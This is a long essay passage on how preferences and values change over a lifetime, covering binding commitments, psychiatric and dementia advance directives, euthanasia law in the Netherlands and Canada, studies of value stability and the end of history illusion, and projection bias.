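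Suppose two people both want to go to the cinema, but each expects a film that the other would hate. By the Pareto criterion, they should go because they both want to. Pettigrew thinks that their agreement is superficial, since they want to go only because of these conflicting expectations. An earlier and a later self can likewise both favour moving abroad, one because she expects a quiet life and the other because she expects an exciting one. At most one of them is right about what the move would bring, so their agreement is a poor reason to move.

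## Decisions that bind a later self

In Pettigrew's example, Fernando commits part of his pension to charity and cannot reverse this when he retires, whatever he wants by then. A binding decision like this lets an earlier self determine what happens to a later self who may object.

People bind themselves for two different reasons. One is to guard against a temporary lapse. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He gets his crew to plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. His lapse will end once the ship is out of earshot.

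In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade permanently. To guard against this, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

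Someone who writes instructions for her own care in case she develops dementia is in a third position:

| | Beforehand | When the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ulysses** | Wants the ropes | Begs for release | Glad of the ropes |
| **Nobleman** | Wants to give the land away | Wants to keep it | Still wishes he had kept it |
| **Dementia patient** | Wants no treatment that prolongs her life | May be content to live | Never regains her earlier view |

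Ulysses is the easy case because the self who objects to being tied up lasts only minutes, and the selves before and after him agree. Later agreement doesn't justify the restraint on its own, since a cult could lock up a recruit until he was grateful for it. But the ropes don't change what Ulysses thinks. Before the singing starts he wants to get home, and he wants that again when it stops.

The nobleman never returns to his earlier view. If he asks his wife at fifty to revoke the document, Parfit suggests, she may think she can't, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her. This treats the two as something like different people, which also weakens the young man's position, because he has then given away somebody else's inheritance. If they are the same person, the man of fifty can release her.

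A better defence is that people can make gifts they will regret. If the nobleman had owned the land at twenty-five and given it away, nobody would think he could demand it back after becoming a conservative. But this defence gives his socialist ideals no special authority, since a young reactionary could use the same kind of document to keep his estates from the socialist he might become.

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

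While they are well, some people with a severe episodic mental illness make a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, instructing clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the 1970s and to patients' experience of getting treatment too late to prevent harm. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Netherlands has had legal provisions for these directives since 2008.

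The main difficulty is deciding when a directive should take effect. If clinicians wait until the patient has clearly lost the capacity to decide about treatment, they may be too late to prevent harm. If they act at the first signs of an episode, they may be overruling someone who is still competent to refuse.

In late 2017, Gergel's team invited the 20,134 people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK to complete an online survey. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 percent thought self-binding was a good idea, 13 percent were undecided and 10 percent were against it. The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 of these respondents. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89 percent mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Several described themselves as a different person during an episode.

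The 77 percent is a poor estimate of how many people with bipolar disorder would authorise their own forced treatment. Only 5.61 percent of those on the mailing list completed the survey. Respondents read that some people think self-binding is a good idea before saying whether clinicians should respect a care plan that the person no longer agreed with during an episode. The question did not mention compulsion, but many respondents had experienced it. Among those who gave reasons, 193 had been in hospital under the Mental Health Act at least once, and 165 of them (85 percent) supported the idea, compared with 82 percent of everyone who gave reasons.

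Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly records the views of the self who does the binding. Many had also recovered from severe episodes, so they could speak for the self who looks back afterwards. Their support is therefore better evidence than a healthy person's guess about what she would want.

The opponents show that the comparison with Ulysses doesn't fit everyone. Of the 65 who gave reasons for rejecting the idea, 26 said their thinking when ill is still valid. One respondent enjoyed being manic, got a lot done and made important life changes while manic, and found depression far more destructive. They expected a psychiatrist to push for a directive that covered mania too. Such a directive would express the psychiatrist's view of mania, which the patient rejects even when well.

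### Margo and the authority of an earlier choice

The best-known argument for following directives in dementia is based on a real patient, Margo, a 54-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described his visits to her in 1991. Margo loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted the same picture over and over, and enjoyed reading mysteries although she kept losing her place. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

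In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might get after developing Alzheimer's. If she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, should her doctors treat her?

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having experiences we enjoy, like eating a good sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what we think makes our lives good as a whole, such as raising our children well or finishing worthwhile work. Margo's experiential interests favour the antibiotics. But when she could still think about her life as a whole, she decided that ending it in dementia would spoil it, and Dworkin holds that she still has this critical interest even though she has forgotten it.

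He also appeals to autonomy, arguing that we respect people's choices because choosing lets them shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier refusal is the choice that autonomy requires us to respect.

Bykvist distinguishes the value of a period from the value of a whole life. On his diagonal rule, Margo's years with dementia are good for her while she lives them, because she likes them. But he allows her earlier attitude to affect the value of her life as a whole. Suppose she rates these years at 4 and her earlier self rated them at −10. If the earlier attitude gets half weight, the years add 4 − 5 = −1 to her life, so her life would be better without them. If it gets less than two-fifths weight, they make her life better. Dworkin's argument works in this example only if the weight is above two-fifths, and we can accept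 that critical interests exist without knowing how much weight to give them.

Dworkin's argument is weakest as a justification for letting Margo die while she is happy. He concedes that we might have other good reasons to treat her as she now wishes, though he thinks this would violate her autonomy. That concession means her directive doesn't settle what her doctors should do.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors and courts should protect the patient in front of them. She doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin assumes about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take life as it comes. People may also sign directives with little idea of what dementia is like, and once they lose competence, they can't revise them in light of what they experience. Dresser adds that if dementia makes someone a different person, it is unclear why the earlier person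 should have any authority over her.

Dresser's position leaves people with little control over a condition that may last for years. Smaller cases are also a problem for it. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian with dementia starts reaching for the sausages on other people's plates. If only her present experience counts, the staff have no reason to offer her something else she would enjoy slightly less. Many of us would think they do, even if the reason is too weak to justify taking away a pleasure she would really miss.

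Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both sides underestimate what patients can still do. People who value something, rather than just wanting it, think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and they often judge themselves by how well they live up to it. Jaworska thinks people can value things in this way without remembering much of their past or having a view of their life as a whole. One of her examples is a man with Alzheimer's disease who was proud of taking part in a research project and regarded the group games at his day centre as filler. Patients like him may need help to act on their values, but Jaworska thinks carers who respect their autonomy should follow the values they have now.

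Jaworska's argument is a good reply to Dworkin's claim that such patients have lost the capacity for autonomy. But it applies only while patients can still value things, and they lose that capacity as the disease progresses. Firlik's description shows that Margo liked her sandwiches, but not that she would have thought it a mistake to stop caring about them. If she merely liked things, Jaworska's argument doesn't apply to her, and the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser remains unsettled in her case.

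### The Dutch euthanasia case

Buijsen's *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* describes a case that came before the Dutch courts, involving a 74-year-old woman whose mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after she was herself diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, the woman wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but while she was "still somewhat competent". About a year before her death, she changed this to "when I consider the time right". She told her general practitioner several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. At home she often said that she wanted to die, but not yet.

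Once she was in a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to carry out the directive. When the geriatrician asked her whether she wanted to die, she said more than once that things weren't that bad yet. One doctor who saw her there found her cheerful. After consulting two independent physicians, the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in her coffee. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip, and later woke and tried to sit up. Her family held her down while the geriatrician injected the rest of the drug.

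The official bodies disagreed about whether this was permissible. The euthanasia review committee accepted that the woman was suffering unbearably, but it found the request unclear and thought the geriatrician should have stopped when the woman resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the geriatrician, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. In the criminal case, the District Court of The Hague found that the geriatrician had acted with due care.

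The main disagreement was whether the woman's request depended on her still agreeing when the time came. The phrases she had added, "when I consider the time right" and "at my request", suggest that it did. On that reading, the request lapsed once she could no longer judge the time for herself. The District Court replied that this would make the directive pointless, since it would only announce a request she would make later.

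In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the District Court's decision. In the summary of its ruling, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) set out these conditions for euthanasia in advanced dementia:

- The patient must have asked in writing for euthanasia in a situation where advanced dementia prevents her from expressing her will. Doctors may interpret the document in the light of other evidence of what she intended.
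- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Dementia can cause such suffering even without another illness.
- Nothing she says or does may show that her condition differs from the one she described in her request.

The court also saw reason for doctors to consult two independent physicians, and it allowed them to sedate a patient beforehand if she might behave unpredictably. It set aside the appeal board's warning. But the procurator general had brought both cases only to clarify the law, and the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that such rulings have no legal consequences for the parties.

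Under this ruling, once a patient can no longer form a will about euthanasia, what she says doesn't automatically withdraw her request, though it can still be evidence that her situation isn't the one she had in mind. The ruling therefore supports only part of Dworkin's position. A directive can authorise, but not oblige, a doctor to act without the patient's present agreement, and only if she is suffering. A woman as happy as Margo could not receive euthanasia in the Netherlands, whatever she had written.

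Buijsen objects that the Supreme Court relied only on parliamentary documents about twenty years old and never mentioned fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects both the right to life and the right to decide about one's own death, and he thinks the court should have explained how its reading of the statute respects both. He also points out that if we read the statute literally, only a patient in a deep coma is unable to express her will. Doctors reported 947 deaths by euthanasia in the dementia category from 2012 to 2019, and only 14 of them were based on a written directive.

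### Quebec's advance requests

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical aid in dying since October 2024. Someone with a serious and incurable illness that will take away her capacity can specify, while still competent, when she would want to die. Canada's Criminal Code still prohibited this. *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026), from AQDMD, an association that campaigns for assisted dying, reports that some professionals were reluctant to act for fear of prosecution, despite reassuring guidelines from Quebec's prosecutors.

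The summary of the Commission sur les soins de fin de vie's *Rapport annuel d’activités 2024-2025* has the latest official figures: 6,268 people in Quebec received medical aid in dying between April 2024 and March 2025, which was 7.9 percent of all deaths. The summary doesn't count advance requests separately. The Gentle Light's *Quebec's advance-request MAID program presents a complex example for other jurisdictions* gives an unofficial figure of more than 2,100 advance requests approved since October 2024, though an approved request may be years away from being carried out.

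In October 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-41, which would let other provinces follow Quebec in allowing advance requests for medical assistance in dying (MAID). According to BLG's *Bill C-41* (2026), a law firm's summary, the person would have to list "observable clinical manifestations" of her illness that she expects to cause her intolerable suffering. Even if all the conditions in her request were met, she would also have to be suffering intolerably at the time, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026). The Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access* reports that the justice minister confirmed that patients who were still content with their lives would not qualify. If assessors were unsure whether consent was still valid, they would have to wait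 thirty days. In mid-November, CityNews' *Liberals limit debate on assisted dying bill as Conservatives call for changes* (2026) reported that the House of Commons had limited second-reading debate on the bill to one day.

Demontigny, a Quebec woman, told Lethbridge News Now that one condition in her advance request is whether she can still remember her children. She presumably thinks forgetting them would be bad in itself, even if it did not distress her at the time. Under Bill C-41, forgetting them would not be enough for her request to apply. If she no longer recognised her children but enjoyed their visits, her earlier judgement about such a life would have no legal effect.

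### How stable are end-of-life preferences?

A directive's authority also depends on whether it records a settled view. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma et al., 2014) reviewed studies that had asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same.

A newer review is less reassuring. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, note that earlier reviews relied on studies that questioned patients only twice, a short time apart. They collected 25 later studies, covering 5,711 seriously ill patients. In 10 of them, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the 15 best studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about 7 percentage points higher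 for each additional round of questions.

Part of this increase comes from counting anyone who ever changed. Suppose 15 percent of patients change their answer each time researchers repeat a question, whatever they said earlier. After six repeats, 62 percent will have changed at least once, although the patients are no less stable than they were after the first. Some of them will also have returned to their original answer. So "more than half changed" doesn't mean that a directive written at the start would be wrong for more than half of them at the end.

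The stability of preferences also depends on what people are asked about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks, starting with 82 participants. Of those with complete answers, 86 percent were stable in the importance they gave to being comfortable, but only 61 percent were stable in the importance they gave to extending their lives. Directives that refuse life-prolonging treatment depend on the second preference. Murali and colleagues, however, found no difference in how often people changed their broad goals and their choices about particular treatments.

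These findings weaken directives as evidence of what a patient would want now. They are less of a problem for Dworkin's argument from autonomy, because people can also change their wills, and we follow the latest version. But a directive may be the latest version only because the patient then lost the capacity to change it. If she had been going back and forth, which answer binds her depends on when she happened to become incompetent.

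Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, and rely less on documents written in advance. That is good advice for patients who will still be able to decide, but someone else will have to decide for a patient with advanced dementia. A directive she reaffirmed several times over the years would then deserve more weight than one she signed once. The Dutch patient's repeated statements to her general practitioner about nursing homes are better evidence of a settled wish than either version of her clause, though she made them in the year when she was probably losing the competence to decide.

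## How much preferences and values change, and whether people foresee it

The woman in Nagel's case reverses her view of adventure and quiet over fifty years. Her case is hypothetical, and how much real people change is an empirical question. Psychologists have mostly studied it by asking people about their values, meaning the general ideals they consider important in life. Values are broader than desires, so someone who wants a quiet cottage because she values security may later stop wanting the cottage but still value security just as much.

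Many of these studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts ten basic values into four groups. Conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) conflict with openness to change (pleasure, excitement and thinking for oneself). Self-transcendence, or care for other people and the wider world, conflicts with self-enhancement, the pursuit of success and power.

### Following the same people for years

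In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) tested the common assumption among researchers that values settle in early adulthood. They used data from 242 German peace activists and sympathisers, who rated ten values about every three and a half years from 1999 to 2017. The participants' average age was 28 at the start and 46 at the end. On a scale from 0 to 8, their average rating of conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16, and self-transcendence rose from 6.19 to 6.41. Self-enhancement fell by 0.2. Openness to change dipped in their thirties and then returned to its earlier level.

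These changes are modest. The largest, in conservation, is about two-fifths of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people in a group differ. Highly educated activists who keep answering surveys for eighteen years are also an unusual group, so Smallenbroek and colleagues repeated the analysis with a representative German panel. The trends were similar, except that openness to change fell overall. All four groups of values changed up to age 40.

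Dutch studies also suggest that younger adults' values change more. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people for twelve years and found that change occurred mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation in the sample. Some values, such as conformity, hardly changed. People who answer every survey for twelve years may have unusual values, so Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used 10,860 members of the same panel, including people who had answered only once or twice. They also found more change among younger adults.

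The direction of change is less certain. Conservation values rose in both German samples, which fits the saying that people get more conservative with age, but fell in a three-year study in New Zealand.

### Why a stable average can hide change

A group's average can stay the same while its members change a lot, because increases for some offset decreases for others. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, report on 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions about nine years apart. The averages were 7.91, 7.98 and 7.94, but between the first and last surveys, satisfaction rose for 36 percent, fell for 30 percent and stayed about the same for the rest.

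Researchers therefore also look at rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores at one time and their scores later. A correlation of 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, even if the group's average had changed. Among the German activists, the correlations between one survey and the next ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. People who cared more about tradition than their peers usually still did three and a half years later, but many people's positions relative to their peers changed.

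Some of this movement isn't real change. Differences between the same person's answers at different times made up a little over 40 percent of the variation in the activists' ratings. Smallenbroek and colleagues attribute these differences to change within individuals, but some come from a bad mood or a hasty answer. Steady individual trends explained only about 3 to 6 percent of the variation.

Comparing short and long intervals gives a rough idea of how much of the measured change is noise. In studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu review, the correlation averaged 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Few people's values change much in six weeks, so most of the shortfall from 1 to 0.75 is probably noise. If all of it is, the true correlation over one to two years is about 0.56 / 0.75 = 0.75. The activists' correlations over three and a half years averaged 0.61, which is no lower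 than the uncorrected figure for one to two years. The studies used different questionnaires, so we can't compare them exactly, but it doesn't look as if small changes steadily add up to quite different values.

Major events can have larger effects. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies in which values changed after migration, raising children, terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Most such studies cover only a short period around the event, so we can't tell from them how long the changes last.

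People also choose many of the events that change them. One study measured the values of English police trainees before their training and again nine months later. Its results suggest that people who already care about a value are more likely to develop it further than people who hold opposing values. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri values self-direction but expects police training to make her value conformity. She may be right, but the training is probably more likely to strengthen that value in someone who already holds it.

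The values people care about most seem to be the most stable. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. They found this tendency in values but not in personality traits, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects how people use rating scales.

### The end of history illusion

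Even if people change only moderately, they may expect to change less than they do. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) claimed that people of all ages make this mistake, believing that they have changed a lot but will change little from now on.

Quoidbach and colleagues studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. About 80 percent were women. In the main studies, participants described themselves as they were now, and then either as they had been ten years earlier or as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

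| | Participants | What they were asked about | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Personality** | 7,519 | Ten personality items | 0.14 |
| **Values** | 2,717 | Importance of ten basic values | 0.46 |
| **Preferences** | 7,130 | Favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and best friend | 0.19 |

In each case, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. We can read the last column roughly as a correlation, so the gap was small for personality and preferences but large for values. The gap for values and preferences shrank with age but remained even among the oldest participants.

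A smaller study asked 170 people recruited online, Americans and others, what they would pay for a concert. One group named their current favourite band and estimated what they would pay now to see it in ten years. The other group named their favourite band of ten years ago and estimated what they would pay to see it in the coming week. The averages were $129 in the first group and $80 in the second. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now. But the prices were hypothetical, the two groups were pricing different bands, and the second group had already had ten years to see theirs.

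### Are the predictions wrong, or the memories?

The gap between how much change people predict and how much they remember doesn't show which is mistaken. Perhaps 30-year-olds predict correctly and 40-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that it would be easier to believe people underestimate future change if there were data on how much they had actually changed.

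Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this worry. They took a survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about nine years apart, and calculated how closely each person's two results agreed. On a measure where 1 means no change, the agreement was 0.52. In their own sample, present personality agreed with remembered personality at 0.51 and with predicted personality at 0.65. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

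The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups were in different countries and took different personality tests. Noise also affects the figures differently. The Americans took their two tests years apart, so changes of mood and careless answers would lower the agreement between them, while the other participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting. Someone who predicted her future personality perfectly could therefore still appear to have underestimated how much she would change.

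Berreby explains an objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg that applies even if the memories are accurate. Suppose you think each of your five favourites has a 40 percent chance of being different in ten years. If asked about each one separately, you should answer "the same" every time, since that is more likely. You would then predict no changes, even though you expect two on average. People ten years older would remember two changes on average, so the result would look like an illusion even though your expectations were right.

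The supplement to *The End of History Illusion* supports this objection. Participants answered the preference questions on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some uncertainty. The researchers later reduced the answers to "same" or "different" for clarity. On the original scale the gap was 0.06, about a third of the reported 0.19.

Ellenberg's objection doesn't explain all the findings. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 1,163 people only how much they had changed or would change "as a person". People who expected to change could say so even if they didn't know in what way. Participants still predicted less change than others remembered, but this result, too, depends on the memories being accurate.

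### Checking predictions against what happened

The better test is to record people's predictions and later compare them with what happens. Harris and Busseri did this for life satisfaction with three surveys. In the second, participants rated their lives at the time, ten years earlier and as they expected them to be ten years later. The first and third surveys recorded how satisfied they actually were at the earlier and later times.

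About 38 percent of people correctly predicted how much their satisfaction would change, 36 percent predicted too little change and 26 percent too much. Many errors were about the direction of change. Younger and middle-aged adults tended to expect an improvement that didn't come, and people over 60 tended to be too pessimistic.

Participants also misremembered how satisfied they had been ten years earlier, recalling an average of 7.45 when they had reported 7.91. They therefore thought their satisfaction had risen by about half a point, but it had risen by only 0.07. If people exaggerate changes in their values in the same way, memory is a poor standard for judging predictions. Life satisfaction is not a value, though, and people may find it easier to imagine their circumstances improving than their ideals changing.

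Comparisons between countries also point towards memory. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked 82 British and 135 Chinese students to rate the importance of ten values, now and either ten years ago or ten years ahead. The average differences from their present ratings were:

| | Remembered change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
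| **British students** | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| **Chinese students** | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The two groups predicted almost the same amount of change, but the British students remembered much more. Guo and Spina think this is because the past feels closer to Chinese people, who therefore assume that less has changed since. If so, the gap between remembered and predicted change among the British students comes at least partly from how people reconstruct the past, rather than from a failure to foresee the future. The students were only about 20, so they were comparing themselves with who they were at about ten, but this was true of both groups.

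When the students said how much their values would change, instead of rating each value, the British did predict less change than the Chinese. So the two groups sometimes differ in their predictions as well as their memories.

The cultural difference is smaller in larger samples. *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) compared about 4,000 Americans with about 1,000 Japanese people. Remembered change in life satisfaction exceeded predicted change by 0.34 points on an eleven-point scale in the United States and by 0.16 in Japan. Nationality explained very little of the variation between people.

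Young adults who expect to change less than they remember changing can be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, participants aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected to stay about the same over the next ten. This roughly matches the average pattern for openness, which rises until adolescence and then levels off until old age.

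### A dataset on everyday preferences

A newer study, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), followed more ordinary preferences over a few months, rather than general values over ten years. The team collected the data while building a test of whether AI models keep up with a user's changing preferences, and released it for other researchers to use.

Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time they rated the same 52 preferences, on topics such as food, exercise, planning and risk, on a seven-point scale. They also predicted their own ratings in the later surveys. In addition, they described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

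Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this standard, 17.5 percent of 470 events that had happened or were under way changed preferences. The result depends heavily on how large a move has to be:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
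| 4 points | 6.6% |

Three points is a big move, the same as going from neutral to the top of the scale. But people sometimes give different answers without having changed, and Li and colleagues report no baseline for how often this happens. Suppose nobody's preferences changed, but each rating had a 13 percent chance of moving three points or more through noise. If these chances were independent, two to five of the six ratings would still move after about 18 percent of events. We don't know whether 13 percent is realistic, so we can't say how much of the 17.5 percent is real change.

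Li and colleagues left out planned events that were delayed or cancelled, but data on these may help show whether the events themselves caused the changes in ratings. If ratings changed as often after a cancelled holiday as after one that took place, the holiday was probably not the cause. A cancellation can itself affect what someone wants, so the comparison would be imperfect but still useful.

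*HorizonBench* also gives no results on how accurate the predictions were, though its Appendix C lists this as a possible use of the data. Comparing each person's predictions with their own later ratings would avoid relying on memory, and could reveal projection bias, the tendency to expect future wants to be too much like present ones. But the comparison would cover only three months and a narrow group. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training.

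### What to assume about yourself in ten years

A person's current values are a good starting point for predicting what she will value in ten years. In the German activist study, the figures for how much each person's ratings varied imply a correlation of about 0.57 between ratings in any two surveys over the eighteen years. If ratings follow a bell curve, a person who values tradition more than 84 percent of her peers do has about a three in four chance of still rating it above average in another survey. Her chances are probably somewhat better, because some of the apparent change is noise.

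She should also allow for some drift in her values, especially if she is under 40. If she is like the Germans in these studies, she will probably come to care a little more about other people and about order and tradition, and a little less about success. Becoming a parent or moving to another country could change her more. We can't tell from these studies how often people reverse their values as completely as the woman in Nagel's case, because they mostly report averages and correlations. But they do suggest that a typical adult should not expect such a reversal over ten years.

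Ellenberg's point about predictions also applies here. Even if the best guess about each of a person's values is that it won't change, she shouldn't expect them all to stay the same. If each of ten values has an 80 percent chance of staying roughly as it is, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is only about 11 percent. She can therefore reasonably make plans that depend on one or two strongly held values, but she should be more careful about a plan that will suit her only if she hardly changes.

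## Why people mispredict what they will want

A person who plans for her later wants usually starts from what she wants now and adjusts for the changes she expects. If she adjusts too little, she shows projection bias, and her plans will suit her present self better than her later one. Most of the good evidence concerns changes much smaller than the one in Nagel's case, such as getting hungry or coming to own a mug, because researchers can cause these changes and check people's predictions within days.

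In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. A hungry shopper, for example, knows she will want less food after dinner but underestimates how much less.

### A model of projection bias

In their model, how much a person likes something depends on what it is and on her state, such as how hungry she is or how used to the thing she has become. Let u(c, s) be how much she really likes *c* in state *s*. If she is now in state *s′*, her prediction of how much she will like *c* in state *s* is

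ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − a) · u(c, s) + a · u(c, s′)

The number *a* ranges from 0, where she predicts correctly, to 1, where she assumes her tastes will not change.

Suppose *a* is 0.4 and a hungry shopper is considering a cake to eat tomorrow after a large dinner. She would value it at 10 now but will value it at 2 then. She predicts a value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so she buys the cake at a price she values at 4, which is more than the cake will be worth to her. A shopper who has just had lunch makes the opposite mistake when she chooses a cake for a time when she will be hungry. She predicts a value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 instead of 10, and may buy too little.

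Such mistakes often don't cancel out when people buy things that last. Suppose a tent costs 230 and is good for 100 days of camping, each worth 2 on average to its owner. That makes the tent worth 200, less than its price. On a sunny morning, a shopper values a day's camping at 3, so she expects an average of 2.4 and thinks the tent is worth 240. On a wet morning, she values a day at 1 and thinks the tent is worth 160. If she passes the shop every week, one sunny morning is enough for her to buy it, and taking a tent back is usually harder than buying one. Loewenstein and his coauthors therefore expect people to buy too many durable goods.

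*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) applies the same formula to tiredness. Suppose each hour of work gives someone a benefit of 7, and the burden of carrying on after *n* hours is *n*, so she ought to stop after seven hours. In the morning, with *a* at 0.4, she expects that burden to be only 0.6*n*, and she plans to work for nearly twelve hours. After four hours she has cut the plan to nine hours in total, and she stops at seven. If she can stop whenever she likes, she therefore works the right amount even though her plans were wrong. But if she promised someone in the morning that she would work twelve hours, she will regret it.

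Loewenstein and colleagues admit that using a single value of *a* is a simplification. Someone who isn't thirsty and has never taken cocaine is probably better at predicting what she will want when thirsty than what she would want as an addict.

### Snacks, mugs and winter clothes

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to arrive at a stated time a week later. The choice was between fruit and things like crisps and chocolate bars. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most of them would be hungry, and the snack was due at one of the same two times. The shares choosing an unhealthy snack were:

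| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry now** | 78% | 42% |
| **Full now** | 56% | 26% |

The numbers in both rows fall from left to right, which shows that people took their future hunger into account. Their present hunger also affected the choice, even though it would have passed long before the snack came.

We can get a rough value of *a* from the table if we assume that 78 and 26 percent reflect what hungry and full people really want. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full moved 36 of the 52 points they should have, from 78 to 42 percent, which makes *a* about 0.31. (One of the paper's tables gives 44 percent instead of 42, which would raise *a* to 0.35.) Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry moved 30 points, from 26 to 56 percent, which makes *a* about 0.42. The calculation treats shares of people as strengths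 of desire, so we shouldn't rely on it much.

Projection bias can't explain one result of Read and van Leeuwen's snack study. When the researchers came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. Among people who were full both times, 26 percent had asked for an unhealthy snack in advance, but about 70 percent now took one. These people were in the same state on both days, so they could have predicted what they would want from what they already wanted. Read and van Leeuwen think they knew they would want an unhealthy snack, but were asking themselves to show self-control the following week that they wouldn't have asked of themselves that day.

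A numerical example shows how someone can reverse her choice without mispredicting anything. Suppose fruit is worth 25 to her at once and 200 later, chocolate is worth 100 at once and 100 later, and she counts everything after the present moment at half its value. When she is about to eat, fruit comes to 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate to 100 + 50 = 150, so she chooses chocolate. A week in advance, she halves all the numbers, so she prefers fruit by 112.5 to 100.

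So the experiment is good evidence that present hunger influences choices for other times, but the size of the error depends on which choice we treat as what people really want. If it is the choice they make when the snack arrives, the 78 and 26 percent figures were the wrong baseline.

Experiments with coffee mugs avoid this problem because mugs don't tempt people. People who own a mug usually want more for it than others will pay. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which each group guessed the other's price, with a reward for accuracy. Owners wanted $6.37 on average, but non-owners guessed $4.39. Non-owners would pay $1.85 on average, but owners guessed $3.93. Both groups adjusted their own price in the right direction, but only a little over half as far as they should have. These were guesses about other people, but in a separate study, people who imagined owning a mug predicted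 a lower selling price than they asked for once they had one.

Evidence also comes from real purchases. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items and found that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F lower. Returns are a better test than orders because a cold day might simply remind someone that she needs a coat, in which case she would keep it. The effect is small for such a large drop in temperature, but it includes only mistakes bad enough for customers to send the item back.

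### Predicting feelings

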